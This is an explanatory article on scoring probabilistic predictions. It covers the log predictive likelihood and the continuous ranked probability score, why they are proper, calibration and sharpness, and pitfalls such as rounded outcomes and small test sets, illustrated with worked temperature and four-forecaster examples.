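# Scoring Probabilistic Predictions: Log Predictive Likelihood, CRPS and the Limits of Small Test Sets

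## Predictions as distributions, and what makes a scoring rule proper

A probabilistic prediction spreads probability over all the values an unknown quantity might take, whereas an ordinary prediction gives one best guess. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) reports that such predictions had become routine in places such as weather services, the Bank of England's inflation reports and financial risk management. A scoring rule is a function that turns a predicted distribution and the actual outcome into one number, which people can use to grade a model and compare it with others.

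Scoring a probabilistic prediction is awkward because it means comparing a whole distribution with a single outcome. Nobody sees the true distribution behind one day's temperature, for example. Two scoring rules are widely used for continuous outcomes. Log predictive likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density the model gave to the observed outcome, averaged over outcomes. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far the whole predicted distribution lies from the outcome.

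### Densities, cumulative distributions and test sets

Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's noon temperature. Its predictive distribution is the probability distribution it gives for that temperature before anyone measures it. If the distribution is Gaussian (a bell curve), its mean and standard deviation determine it completely. With a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 4 °C², and about 68% of the probability lies between 18 and 22 °C.

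The density gives the probability per degree near each value. At 23 °C it is 0.0648, so the probability of a temperature between 22.9 and 23.1 °C is about 0.0648 × 0.2, or 0.013. A density can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. For example, a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its peak. The cumulative distribution gives the probability of an outcome at or below each value, which is 0.5 at 20 °C and 0.93 at 23 °C. Log predictive likelihood uses the density, and CRPS uses the cumulative distribution.

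A fair grade needs outcomes that played no part in fitting the model, a held-out test set. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, shows why with simulated data. Lindgren drew 20 observations from a known model, fitted a model of the same form to them, and scored both with a close relative of the log score on which lower is better. On those 20 observations the fitted model scored 0.94 and the true model 1.00, so the fit looked better than the process that had produced the data. On 2,000 fresh observations the order reversed, with 1.51 for the fitted model and 1.08 for the true one. (The fresh observations also covered a wider range of inputs, which probably accounts for part of the gap.)

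The mean score is the average score over the n outcomes in the test set. For example, scores of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2 on three outcomes give a mean of 0.5. The mean score estimates the expected score, which is the mean the model would get over unlimited test outcomes.

### Which way the numbers run

From here on, a higher log predictive likelihood is better and a lower CRPS is better. Published conventions vary, even between papers by the same researchers. The standard reference, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007), treats every score as a reward and therefore puts a minus sign in front of CRPS. Also in 2007, Gneiting and colleagues treated every score as a penalty. Most of the more recent literature has switched to penalties, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel,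 2025). For example, *Time-partitioning Gaussian Process Mixture Model* (2026) reports *negative* log predictive density, and *OpenEstimate* (2025), which tests how well language models estimate real-world quantities, uses CRPS. Lower is better in both.

If the thermometer reads 23 °C at noon, the temperature model's log score is ln 0.0648, or −2.74 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A paper that uses the negative form would report 2.74 for the same prediction. The sign of a log score does not show which convention a paper uses, because densities above 1 have positive logarithms and densities below 1 have negative ones. CRPS is never negative in penalty form, so negative CRPS values must be in reward form.

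### Why paying for the stated probability goes wrong

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that scoring forecasts would distort them. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he wrote of forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system", which means working out which forecasts score well instead of studying the weather.

One yes/no event is enough to show the problem. Noarov (2025) describes a company that pays an expert for a probability of rain. The expert states p. If it rains the company pays f(p), and if it stays dry it pays f(1 − p), for some increasing function f. An expert who privately believes the chance of rain is q therefore expects

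q f(p) + (1 − q) f(1 − p).

The company wants an f for which this sum is largest at p = q and nowhere else.

The obvious rule, paying the expert the probability given to whatever happened, so that f(p) = p, rewards exaggeration. If the expert believes the chance of rain is 0.7, they earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average by reporting 0.7, and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 by reporting 1. The expected payment for reporting p is 0.3 + 0.4p, which keeps rising until p = 1. The expert will therefore say "certain" whenever they think rain is more likely than not, and the company won't be able to tell a 55% day from a 95% day.

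A logarithmic payment, f(p) = ln p, removes the temptation. (The amounts are negative, but the company can add a fixed fee without changing anything that matters.)

| Stated probability of rain | Expected payment when f(p) = p | Expected payment when f(p) = ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.58 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.765 |
| 1 | 0.70 | minus infinity |

The slope of the expected logarithmic score is 0.7/p − 0.3/(1 − p), which equals zero only at p = 0.7. Raising the stated probability improves the expert's expected score until p reaches 0.7, after which the growing loss on dry days outweighs the small gain on wet ones.

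Brier's own remedy was a quadratic penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it does not, so the same expert's expected penalty is 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the weather, and no choice of p can reduce it. The squared term is the extra expected penalty for stating a probability other than the one the expert believes, and it is zero only when p = 0.7.

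### Proper and strictly proper

The general definition carries the same idea over to any kind of outcome. Write S(P, y) for the score of the predictive distribution P when the outcome y occurs, and S(P, Q) for the expected score of P when the outcomes really come from the distribution Q. For a rule on which lower is better, the rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. For a rule on which higher is better, the inequality turns round. Under a proper rule no prediction has a better expected score than the true distribution; under a strictly proper rule every other prediction does worse. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, and so is CRPS as long as the distributions have finite means.

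Squared error is a common example of a scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper. Lindgren shows that the expected squared error of a predicted mean is the true variance plus the squared difference between the predicted and true means. Predicting the true mean minimises this error regardless of the predicted spread, so a prediction could be ten times too certain without worsening the score.

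Improper rules can look sensible. Gneiting and Raftery examine the continuous version of the company's first payment scheme, which pays the predictive density at the outcome without taking the logarithm. If the true distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a forecaster who states that distribution receives 0.28 on average. A forecaster who instead spreads all the probability evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 receives 0.38, although 62% of outcomes fall outside that interval. Gneiting and Raftery find the same fault in the predictive model choice criterion, which adds the predicted variance to the squared error and so appears to penalize both inaccuracy and vagueness. When the true variance is 1, an honest forecaster's average penalty is 2, while a forecaster who predicts the correct mean with zero variance has an average penalty of 1.

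All of this concerns expected scores. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the true model's advantage as holding "in the long term", so it isn't guaranteed over a short run of outcomes. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 each day, and one expert always forecasts 0.7 while another always forecasts 0.9. On a single day, the overconfident expert gets the better logarithmic score whenever it rains, which is 70% of the time. Over five independent days, the overconfident expert scores better only if it rains on all five, because each wet day gains 0.25 nats over the other expert and one dry day loses 1.10. This happens with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the worse expert gets the better score in roughly one such test out of six, even though the scoring rule is strictly proper.

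### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If rain forecasts are calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other stated probability. For continuous outcomes, 90% prediction intervals should contain about 90% of the outcomes. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues describe the aim of forecasting as making the predictive distributions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

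Calibration is not enough by itself, since a forecaster can achieve it by forecasting the long-run average every day. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes this point about rain, adding that more refined forecasts would let people fit their decisions to the day. Brier gave a small example in 1950, using ten actual forecasts in which it rained three times. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have matched the frequency and scored 0.42, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The actual forecasts, which distinguished between days, scored 0.19.

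Gneiting and colleagues simulated the continuous counterpart, with one forecaster who knew the current state of the atmosphere and another who knew only the climate. Their 90% intervals contained 90.0% and 90.7% of 10,000 outcomes, respectively, so both forecasters appeared well calibrated. The first forecaster's intervals were sharper, at 3.29 units wide compared with 4.65 for the second. Proper scoring rules depend on both calibration and sharpness, and the logarithmic score and CRPS both ranked the better-informed forecaster first.

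### Where the rules came from

Brier's quadratic score of 1950 dealt with events that fall into a few categories, such as rain or no rain. The logarithmic rule goes back at least to I. J. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), which proposed a way of encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956. The word "proper" seems to date from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy.

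Scoring rules for whole distributions on a continuous scale took longer to develop. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, reduced the problem to yes/no events. They cut the number line at a threshold, scored the stated probability that the outcome falls below it, and added up the scores over all possible thresholds. With the quadratic rule at each threshold, the result is CRPS. In a footnote, they acknowledge that a researcher named Brown had derived an apparently equivalent rule in a different way. The journal version, Matheson and Winkler (1976), *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, is the usual citation today. Gneiting and Raftery later characterised proper rules for outcomes of any kind, and much current teaching material, including Lindgren's notes, takes its theory from their paper.

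### Four forecasters

A simulation in which the truth is known can show what each rule does. The design follows that of Gneiting and colleagues, with different numbers. Each outcome is the sum of two fresh, independent draws from Gaussians with mean 0. The first, k, has variance 3 and is knowable. The second is noise with variance 1, which no one can predict. The outcomes therefore have an overall variance of 4, three quarters of which a well-informed forecaster can account for.

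Four forecasters know k exactly before each outcome. They differ in what they do with it.

| Forecaster | Stated mean | Stated standard deviation | Fault | Outcomes inside the stated 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | k | 1 | none | 90% |
| B | k + 0.5 | 1 | biased | 86% |
| C | k | 0.5 | overconfident | 59% |
| D | k | 2 | underconfident | 99.9% |

Suppose that k is 1.2 and the noise is −0.4, so the outcome is 0.8. A, C and D predicted a mean of 1.2, and B predicted 1.7. The standardised error, z, is the outcome minus the predicted mean, divided by the predicted standard deviation. It is −0.4 for A, −0.9 for B, −0.8 for C and −0.2 for D. D has the smallest standardised error only because its predicted standard deviation is the largest, so a useful scoring rule has to penalise wide predictions as well as large standardised errors. Squared error cannot penalise width, and it gives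 A, C and D the same score on every outcome because their predicted means never differ.

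## Log predictive likelihood

Written as a formula, the log predictive likelihood over n test outcomes is

(1/n) × [ln p₁(y₁) + ln p₂(y₂) + … + ln pₙ(yₙ)],

where y₁ is the first outcome, p₁ is the predictive density for it, and so on. In the four-forecaster example, the outcome was 0.8. The densities there were 0.368 for A, 0.266 for B, 0.579 for C and 0.196 for D, so the scores are −1.00, −1.32, −0.55 and −1.63 nats. The overconfident forecaster, C, comes first because the noise happened to be small this time.

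The score is also called test log-likelihood, predictive log-likelihood or test log-predictive (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024, *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*). Its negative is the negative log predictive density (NLPD), which meteorologists call the ignorance score. Its expected value is the expected log predictive density (elpd). If the test outcomes are independent draws from one source and the elpd is finite, the mean score converges to the elpd as the test set grows, even when the model is wrong.

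### Why the true distribution has the best expected score

Suppose the outcomes come from a distribution Q with density q, and a model states P with density p. The model's expected score is ∫ q(y) ln p(y) dy. A model that stated Q would expect ∫ q(y) ln q(y) dy. The shortfall is the difference between the two:

KL(Q‖P) = ∫ q(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)] dy.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far P is from Q. It takes the logarithm of the true density divided by the stated density at each value, then averages these logarithms over the true distribution of outcomes.

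The log score is strictly proper if this shortfall is never negative and is zero only when P = Q. Both facts follow from the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, which holds for every positive x and is an equality only at x = 1. Putting x = p/q gives

−KL(Q‖P) = ∫ q ln (p/q) dy ≤ ∫ q (p/q − 1) dy ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

The last step works because q integrates to 1, and p integrates to at most 1 over the values where q is positive. For the divergence to be zero, p must equal q wherever outcomes can occur, and then the two distributions are the same. (The argument needs the true distribution's own expected score to be finite.)

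In the example, A states the true distribution given k, so the other forecasters' shortfalls are their divergences from A.

| Forecaster | Score when the outcome was 0.8 | Expected score | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | −1.00 | −1.42 | 0 |
| B (biased) | −1.32 | −1.54 | 0.13 |
| C (overconfident) | −0.55 | −2.23 | 0.81 |
| D (underconfident) | −1.63 | −1.74 | 0.32 |

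C moves from first place to last. C's standard deviation is half the true one and D's is double it, but C's penalty is about two and a half times as large as D's. The divergence is asymmetric, and a distribution that is too narrow receives a larger penalty than one that is too wide by the same factor.

With real data, we cannot calculate a single model's divergence because the term ∫ q ln q depends on the unknown true distribution. That term is the same for every model, so it cancels when we compare two models. The difference between their expected log scores therefore equals the difference between their divergences, which is the main theoretical argument for choosing models by log score.

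### Locality

The score for an outcome depends only on the predictive density at that outcome. Statisticians call such a rule local. Suppose the temperature is 23 °C and two models both gave that value a density of 0.02. Both score −3.91 nats, even if one put most of its remaining probability between 20 and 26 °C and the other put most of it below freezing.

José-Miguel Bernardo proved in 1979 that the log score is essentially the only smooth rule for continuous outcomes that is both local and proper. As Gneiting and Raftery state the theorem, every such rule has the form a ln p(y) + f(y), where a is not negative and f does not depend on the prediction. Since f adds the same amount to every model's score, it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

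If a rule gives the score s(p), where p is the stated density at the outcome, and forecasters maximise their expected score by stating the density q that they believe, then the score must be logarithmic. When a forecaster moves a small amount of probability from around one value, y₁, to around another, y₂, the expected loss at y₁ is q(y₁) s′(q(y₁)) per unit moved, and the expected gain at y₂ is q(y₂) s′(q(y₂)). These must be equal, or moving probability in one direction would raise the expected score. This holds for every pair of values, so q s′(q) is a constant, a, at every density. Then s′(q) = a/q, and s(q) is a ln q plus a constant. Waghmare and Ziegel reach the same result from the general characterisation of proper rules.

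*Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) notes that the theorem needs more than two possible outcomes. If the only outcomes are rain and no rain, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so Brier's quadratic penalty is also local. With three outcomes it is not local, because it depends on how the forecaster divides the remaining probability. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to the outcome that occurs has a Brier penalty of 0.375 if the rest is split evenly between the other two, and 0.5 if it all goes to one of them. The log score is −0.69 in both cases.

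Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules*, loosened the definition of locality to let the score depend on derivatives of the density at the outcome as well as on its value. They found a large class of proper rules that meet this definition, all with a highest derivative of even order, and showed that none exist for odd orders. Multiplying the density by a constant doesn't change the score under these rules, so they suit models whose densities are known only up to a scaling factor, where the log score may take too much computation.

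Bernardo thought that a rule for judging a scientist's final conclusions should be local, counting only the probability given to a small interval around the true value. The rest of the probability went to values that did not occur, and the outcome alone can't show how the scientist should have divided it among them. Under a non-local rule, one model can beat another even though both gave identical densities to everything that happened. Gneiting and Raftery call Bernardo's position debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have proposed rules that take account of distance from the outcome. His view seems most persuasive when the prediction is a statement of belief about a scientific quantity. It seems less persuasive for a council deciding whether to grit its roads, because a forecast that misses by one degree is far more useful to it than one that misses by twenty.

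### Reading the number

A log score of zero has no special meaning, because the score depends on the units of the outcome. Suppose a model predicts a length in metres with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 0.1. If the outcome falls exactly on the predicted mean, the density is 3.99 per metre and the score is 1.38. In centimetres, the same prediction has a density of 0.0399 per centimetre and a score of −3.22. Changing from metres to centimetres lowers every model's score on every outcome by ln 100, or 4.61, so the differences between models stay the same.

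If researchers standardise the outcomes by dividing them by their standard deviation s, each score is higher by ln s than it would be in the original units, and anyone comparing the scores with unstandardised results has to subtract ln s first. Taking logarithms of the outcomes changes each score by an amount that depends on the outcome but is the same for every model.

The difference between two log scores is the log of a ratio of densities. A's expected score is 0.125 nats per outcome higher than B's. Since e^0.125 is 1.13, A gives the outcomes about 13% more density than B, on a geometric average. These ratios multiply across outcomes, so over 30 outcomes the expected difference is 3.75 nats, or a factor of about 43.

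The log score has no lower bound. If a model gives zero density to an outcome that then occurs, its score for that outcome is minus infinity, and so is its average score, however good its other predictions were. A uniform distribution with fixed endpoints can produce such a score. A Gaussian density is never zero, but it can be small enough for one outcome to dominate the average score on a small test set. If the noise in the example is 2.5, which is unusual but not extraordinary, A scores −4.04 and C scores −12.73. Waghmare and Ziegel describe such penalties as harsh, since they apply regardless of how close the forecast was overall.

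The infinite penalty is defensible because Bayes' rule can't revise a probability of zero, whatever evidence arrives, so an event that was given zero probability refutes the prediction if it occurs. A modeller who doesn't mean to make such a strong claim can mix 99% of the original distribution with 1% of a very broad one. This lowers the score by at most about 0.01 nats (−ln 0.99) on any outcome, and the score can never fall more than 4.61 nats (−ln 0.01) below that of the broad distribution.

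### Rounded outcomes and narrow spikes

If a model gives a continuous density but the recorded outcomes take only certain values, a modeller can raise its score without limit by concentrating probability around those values. For example, a thermometer might report whole degrees. The temperature model from the previous section, with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, scores −2.74 when the reading is 23. It gives a probability of 0.0656 to temperatures between 22.5 and 23.5 °C. A second model concentrates all of that probability in a spike 0.01 degrees wide at 23, and does the same at every other whole degree. It contains no more information about the weather than the first, but its density at 23 is 6.56, so it scores 1.88. Making the spikes ten times narrower adds another 2.30 nats, and the modeller can repeat this indefinitely.

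A modeller can inflate the log predictive likelihood even when only some of the data are rounded. Suppose one rainfall reading in ten is exactly zero, and the modeller puts 5% of the probability in a narrow spike at zero. This lowers the log likelihood of each of the other readings by 0.05 nats, but the gain on the zeros grows without limit as the spike narrows.

*Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006) describes a 2005 competition that was meant to test whether machine-learning methods could give good probabilistic predictions as well as good point predictions. Gneiting and Raftery report that the log score encouraged entrants to place artificially high densities on the target values.

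This is consistent with the proof of strict propriety, which assumes that the true distribution has a density, whereas rounded readings have probabilities instead. Gneiting and Raftery's remedies are to use a score based on the cumulative distribution, such as CRPS, or to treat the possible readings as the only outcomes. Under the second remedy, both temperature models score ln 0.0656, or −2.72, and no model can score above zero. A surprisingly high log score is a reason to count how many test outcomes are identical.

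### Computing the score from parameter draws

Many models don't come with a single density. A Bayesian model has a posterior distribution, which describes what the training data imply about its parameters θ, and its predictive density averages over that distribution:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | training data) dθ.

This integral has an exact solution only in some cases. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, note that in the vast majority of cases modellers have to simulate, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for generating random draws from a posterior. With m draws θ₁, …, θₘ, the score for one outcome is approximately

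ln { (1/m) × [p(y | θ₁) + … + p(y | θₘ)] }.

The average over draws goes inside the logarithm. An easy mistake is to take the logarithm for each draw and then average, which gives a lower score whenever the draws disagree. If two draws give an outcome densities of 0.40 and 0.01, the average density is 0.205 and the correct score is −1.58, but the average of the two logarithms is −2.76. The lower figure is the mean score of a forecaster who picks one draw at random and ignores the rest, so it leaves out the benefit of averaging over uncertain parameters. The error tends to be largest for surprising outcomes, where the draws disagree most.

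Even the correct formula is slightly pessimistic when m is small, because the logarithm of a noisy average is, on average, below the logarithm of the true value. For independent draws whose densities at the outcome have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the bias is about 1/(2m), or 0.005 nats with 100 draws. In the tails, where a handful of draws may supply nearly all the density, it can be much larger. (In code, the densities may be too small for the computer to represent, so programmers subtract the largest log density before exponentiating and add it back afterwards.)

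The outcomes can be scored separately or together. The joint score uses the density of the whole test set: for each parameter draw, it multiplies the densities of all n outcomes, then averages these products over the draws and takes the logarithm. If the model treats the outcomes as independent even after allowing for uncertainty about θ, the joint score equals n times the mean score. The two usually differ in a Bayesian model because the outcomes share the same unknown parameters.

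For example, suppose each outcome is Gaussian with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and the posterior for θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares two pairs of outcomes.

| Outcomes | Sum of separate scores | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | −3.66 | −3.14 |
| 1.5 and −1.5 | −3.66 | −4.64 |

The pairs look equally likely when their outcomes are scored separately. The joint score is higher for the first pair because a shared mean makes outcomes tend to fall on the same side of zero. A pair's joint score equals the total the model would get by predicting the first outcome, updating its posterior, and then predicting the second.

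Deshpande and colleagues describe the two scores as ends of a spectrum. The mean of separate scores estimates how well a model will predict one new outcome, using n observations of its performance. The joint score estimates how well it will predict n new outcomes together, but the test set contains only one observation of that, so the estimate is very noisy. Splitting the test set into batches and scoring each batch jointly falls between the two. Ten outcomes make few batches, which favours separate scores unless the application needs joint predictions.

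### When a higher score goes with a worse result

Researchers often use the log score as a proxy for something else. Deshpande and colleagues built examples, most with 10,000 test outcomes, that show how this can go wrong even when sampling error is small.

A higher test log-likelihood does not always mean a closer approximation to the exact Bayesian posterior, although many papers treat it that way. Researchers use approximations because exact posteriors are often impossible to compute. In the first experiment, the team drew 100 observations around a straight line, with noise that grew along the line, and fitted a model that assumed constant noise. They had both the exact posterior and a very accurate approximation to it, and they multiplied the approximation's variance by factors of up to 30. As the approximation got wider, it moved further from the exact posterior, but its log score rose.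 The exact 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07, which excludes zero. The approximation with the highest score had an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, so a researcher who relied on it would have failed to detect a relationship that the exact posterior showed plainly.

The second experiment used SWAG, an existing method that approximates the posterior from the path of an optimiser, rather than inflating anything by hand. The team used it to fit a straight line to 500 observations from a curve, with five learning rates between 0.001 and 10. The largest rate gave the highest log score and the worst approximation of the posterior. Its interval for the slope ran from −4.46 to 0.74, compared with −1.96 to −1.79 for the exact posterior.

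In both cases the model was misspecified, and a wider posterior partly compensated by widening the predictions. But in a third experiment, with ten training observations and a correctly specified model, some approximations also scored significantly higher than the exact posterior. With so little data, the exact posterior can be centred some way from the true parameters, and a moderately wider distribution puts more probability near them. Widening it further eventually lowered the score.

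This happens because the log score estimates a divergence between the model's predictions and the process that generates the outcomes. That divergence does not involve the exact posterior. The wider approximations predicted new data better, even though they matched the exact posterior for the slope less closely.

The team also disputed the belief that a higher log score means smaller errors. They measured error by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared distance between the predicted mean and the outcome. One example used 100 observations from a sine wave with a noise variance of 0.1. The first model could represent the wave, but the team fixed its noise variance at 1.6, sixteen times too high. The second model's noise variance was not fixed, but the model did not fit the wave and mostly predicted the overall average. The first model's RMSE was 0.355 and the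 second's was 0.737, yet the second had a substantially higher log score.

That example depends on a deliberate handicap. The last one is harder to dismiss because the team fitted every free parameter by maximum likelihood on 100,000 observations and tested the models on 395,000 more. The outcomes lay around a straight line through the origin with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. One model had the correct line but the wrong noise shape, while the other had Laplace noise but an intercept fixed at 0.45 instead of 0.

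| Model | Log predictive likelihood (higher is better) | RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct line, Gaussian noise | −1.420 | 1.000 |
| Wrong intercept, Laplace noise | −1.389 | 1.025 |

The standard error of each log score was 0.002, so sampling error does not explain the reversal. The true distribution would have scored −1.347 on average. The wrong noise shape lowered the score by about 0.07 nats from that value, and the wrong intercept lowered it by about 0.04. The wrong intercept also raises RMSE, but the wrong noise shape does not.

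In each experiment the higher-scoring model was closer to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so these results don't count against the log score as a measure of predictive distributions. Deshpande and colleagues say explicitly that they are not condemning it. The results do undermine using the score as evidence about posterior accuracy or point predictions. Two distributions can have a small divergence and still differ greatly in their means and variances, so a researcher who needs an accurate mean should also report squared error.

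## The continuous ranked probability score

Unlike the log score, the CRPS depends on the whole predicted distribution. If F(x) is the predicted cumulative distribution and y is the outcome, then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1{x ≥ y}]² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at or above y and 0 otherwise. The integral runs over the whole number line.

### The score as an area

The CRPS can be shown on a graph with temperature along the bottom and probability, from 0 to 1, up the side. The prediction is a curve that climbs from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. The outcome is a step that stays at 0 until the observed temperature and then jumps to 1. The gap between the two lies below the curve to the left of the step and above the curve to the right. The CRPS is the area of this gap after its height at every temperature has been squared.

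Suppose the temperature model has mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the outcome is 23 °C. At 20 °C the curve is at 0.5 and the step is at 0, so the squared gap is 0.25. At 22 °C the squared gap is 0.71. Just past 23 °C the step is at 1, so the gap is only 0.07 and its square is 0.004. The CRPS is the total area under the squared gap, 1.99 °C, and nearly all of that area is to the left of the outcome.

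The CRPS is easier to calculate by hand for a uniform distribution. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly between 18 and 22 °C and the outcome is 21 °C. Between those limits, the cumulative distribution is a straight line, F(x) = (x − 18)/4. The area under F² to the left of the outcome is 3³/(3 × 16) = 0.5625, and the area under (1 − F)² to the right is 1³/(3 × 16) = 0.0208, so the CRPS is 0.583 °C.

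### Thresholds, quantiles and distances

For any threshold x, F(x) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at or below x. The squared gap at x is Brier's quadratic penalty for that yes/no event. The CRPS therefore adds up the Brier penalties over all thresholds, which is how Matheson and Winkler built it.

scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation of a software package, explains with three ordered categories why the thresholds matter. Call them cold, mild and warm, and suppose the day turns out warm. One forecaster was certain of cold and another was certain of mild. Brier's penalty for categories is 2 for both, and both log scores are minus infinity. If we apply the quadratic penalty to cumulative probabilities instead ("cold", "mild or colder", and so on), the first forecaster is wrong about two thresholds and the second about one, so their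 penalties are 2 and 1. This is the ranked probability score, and the CRPS extends it to a continuous scale.

The same area can be measured across the graph instead of up it. Let q(τ) be the predicted quantile at level τ, meaning the value that the outcome has a stated probability τ of not exceeding. The quantile loss at that level is τ(y − q(τ)) if the outcome lies above the quantile and (1 − τ)(q(τ) − y) if it lies below. The CRPS is twice this loss, integrated over all levels from 0 to 1. To see why, write the squared gap below the outcome as

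F(x)² = ∫ 2τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to F(x).

When we add this up over all x below y, each level τ contributes over the interval from q(τ) to y, which has length y − q(τ). The left-hand area is therefore the integral of 2τ(y − q(τ)) over the levels τ whose quantiles lie below y, and the same argument works on the right. For the uniform prediction, the two parts again come to 0.5625 and 0.0208.

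The quantile form is convenient when a model reports only a few quantiles. *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015), a study of solar radiation forecasts, uses it to compare ensembles (sets of simulated forecasts) with a single-valued forecast. The study treats the single value as a quantile at a chosen level, which loses less information than turning it into a yes/no forecast.

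For predictions with a finite mean, there is also a form that needs no curve at all:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent random draws from the prediction and E denotes the average over them. The first term is how far the draws fall from the outcome on average, and the second is half the average distance between two draws. For the uniform prediction these are 1.25 and 0.667, and the difference is again 0.583.

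We can see why this agrees with the integral by considering each threshold separately. The distance between two points is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separate them. A threshold x below the outcome separates a draw from the outcome with probability F(x), and it separates two draws with probability 2F(x)(1 − F(x)). The formula subtracts half the second probability from the first, so the threshold contributes F(x) − F(x)(1 − F(x)) = F(x)², which is the squared gap in the integral. Above the outcome, the same calculation gives (1 − F(x))², which is again the squared gap.

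Subtracting half the spread stops the score from rewarding false certainty. If the truth is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a forecaster who reports that distribution has an average distance of 1.13 between draws and outcomes. One who puts all the probability on the centre has an average distance of only 0.80, and would get the better score from the first term alone. After the subtraction, the first forecaster scores 0.56 and the second still scores 0.80.

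### Why the true distribution has the lowest expected score

Suppose the outcomes really come from a distribution with cumulative probabilities G(x). At any one threshold, the event has true probability G(x) and stated probability F(x). The expected Brier penalty is

[F(x) − G(x)]² + G(x)[1 − G(x)],

which is the same split as in the rain example, where it was (p − 0.7)² + 0.21. Integrating over all thresholds gives

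expected CRPS of F = ∫ [F(x) − G(x)]² dx + ∫ G(x)[1 − G(x)] dx.

The second integral is the expected score of the true distribution G, which the forecaster can't change. It is finite when G has a finite mean. The first integral is the amount by which the expected score of F exceeds that of G, and it is never negative. It is zero only when F = G, because two cumulative distributions that differ at one value also differ over some interval just above it. The CRPS is therefore strictly proper for distributions with finite means.

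For the four forecasters, who all know k and face noise with a standard deviation of 1, the scores are as follows.

| Forecaster | CRPS when the outcome was 0.8 | Expected CRPS | Expected excess over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.297 | 0.564 | 0 |
| B (biased) | 0.537 | 0.634 | 0.070 |
| C (overconfident) | 0.238 | 0.610 | 0.046 |
| D (underconfident) | 0.499 | 0.656 | 0.092 |

As with the log score, C has the best score on this one outcome and A has the best expected score. But C comes second in expected CRPS and last in expected log score. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, describes a family of examples that includes C and D. The true distribution is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the two forecasts have standard deviations σ and 1/σ, for some σ above 1. The wider forecast has the better expected log score, while the narrower one has the better expected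 CRPS. Strict propriety doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't determine how two wrong forecasts rank.

### Units, single guesses and awkward distributions

The squared gap has no units and the integral is over temperature, so the CRPS is in degrees. For forecasts of length, changing the units from metres to centimetres multiplies every score by 100 but does not change the ranking.

If a forecaster gives a single value, the predicted curve is also a step. The gap between the two steps is 1 from the guess to the outcome and 0 everywhere else, so the CRPS is the absolute error. A guess of 20 °C scores 3 when the outcome is 23 °C, compared with 1.99 for the temperature model. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this lets us compare probabilistic and single-valued forecasts directly. A fifth forecaster who gave k as a single guess would have an expected CRPS of 0.798, worse than any of the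 four.

The CRPS also works for predictions that have no density, because it is computed from the cumulative curve. A rainfall forecast, for example, may give a 60% chance to exactly zero, and the curve then jumps at zero. For the same reason, narrow spikes in the density barely improve the CRPS. Spikes at whole degrees could raise the temperature model's log score without limit, but they improve its CRPS for a reading of 23 °C only from 1.989 to 1.984, and making them narrower has almost no further effect.

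### Estimating the score from draws

Many models produce random draws instead of a formula for the predictive density, so the density must be estimated before the log score can be computed. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, warn that this estimate is fragile, since the score of an outcome in the tail can depend heavily on how much the analyst smooths the draws. The CRPS can be computed directly from the distances between the draws and the outcome and the distances among the draws.

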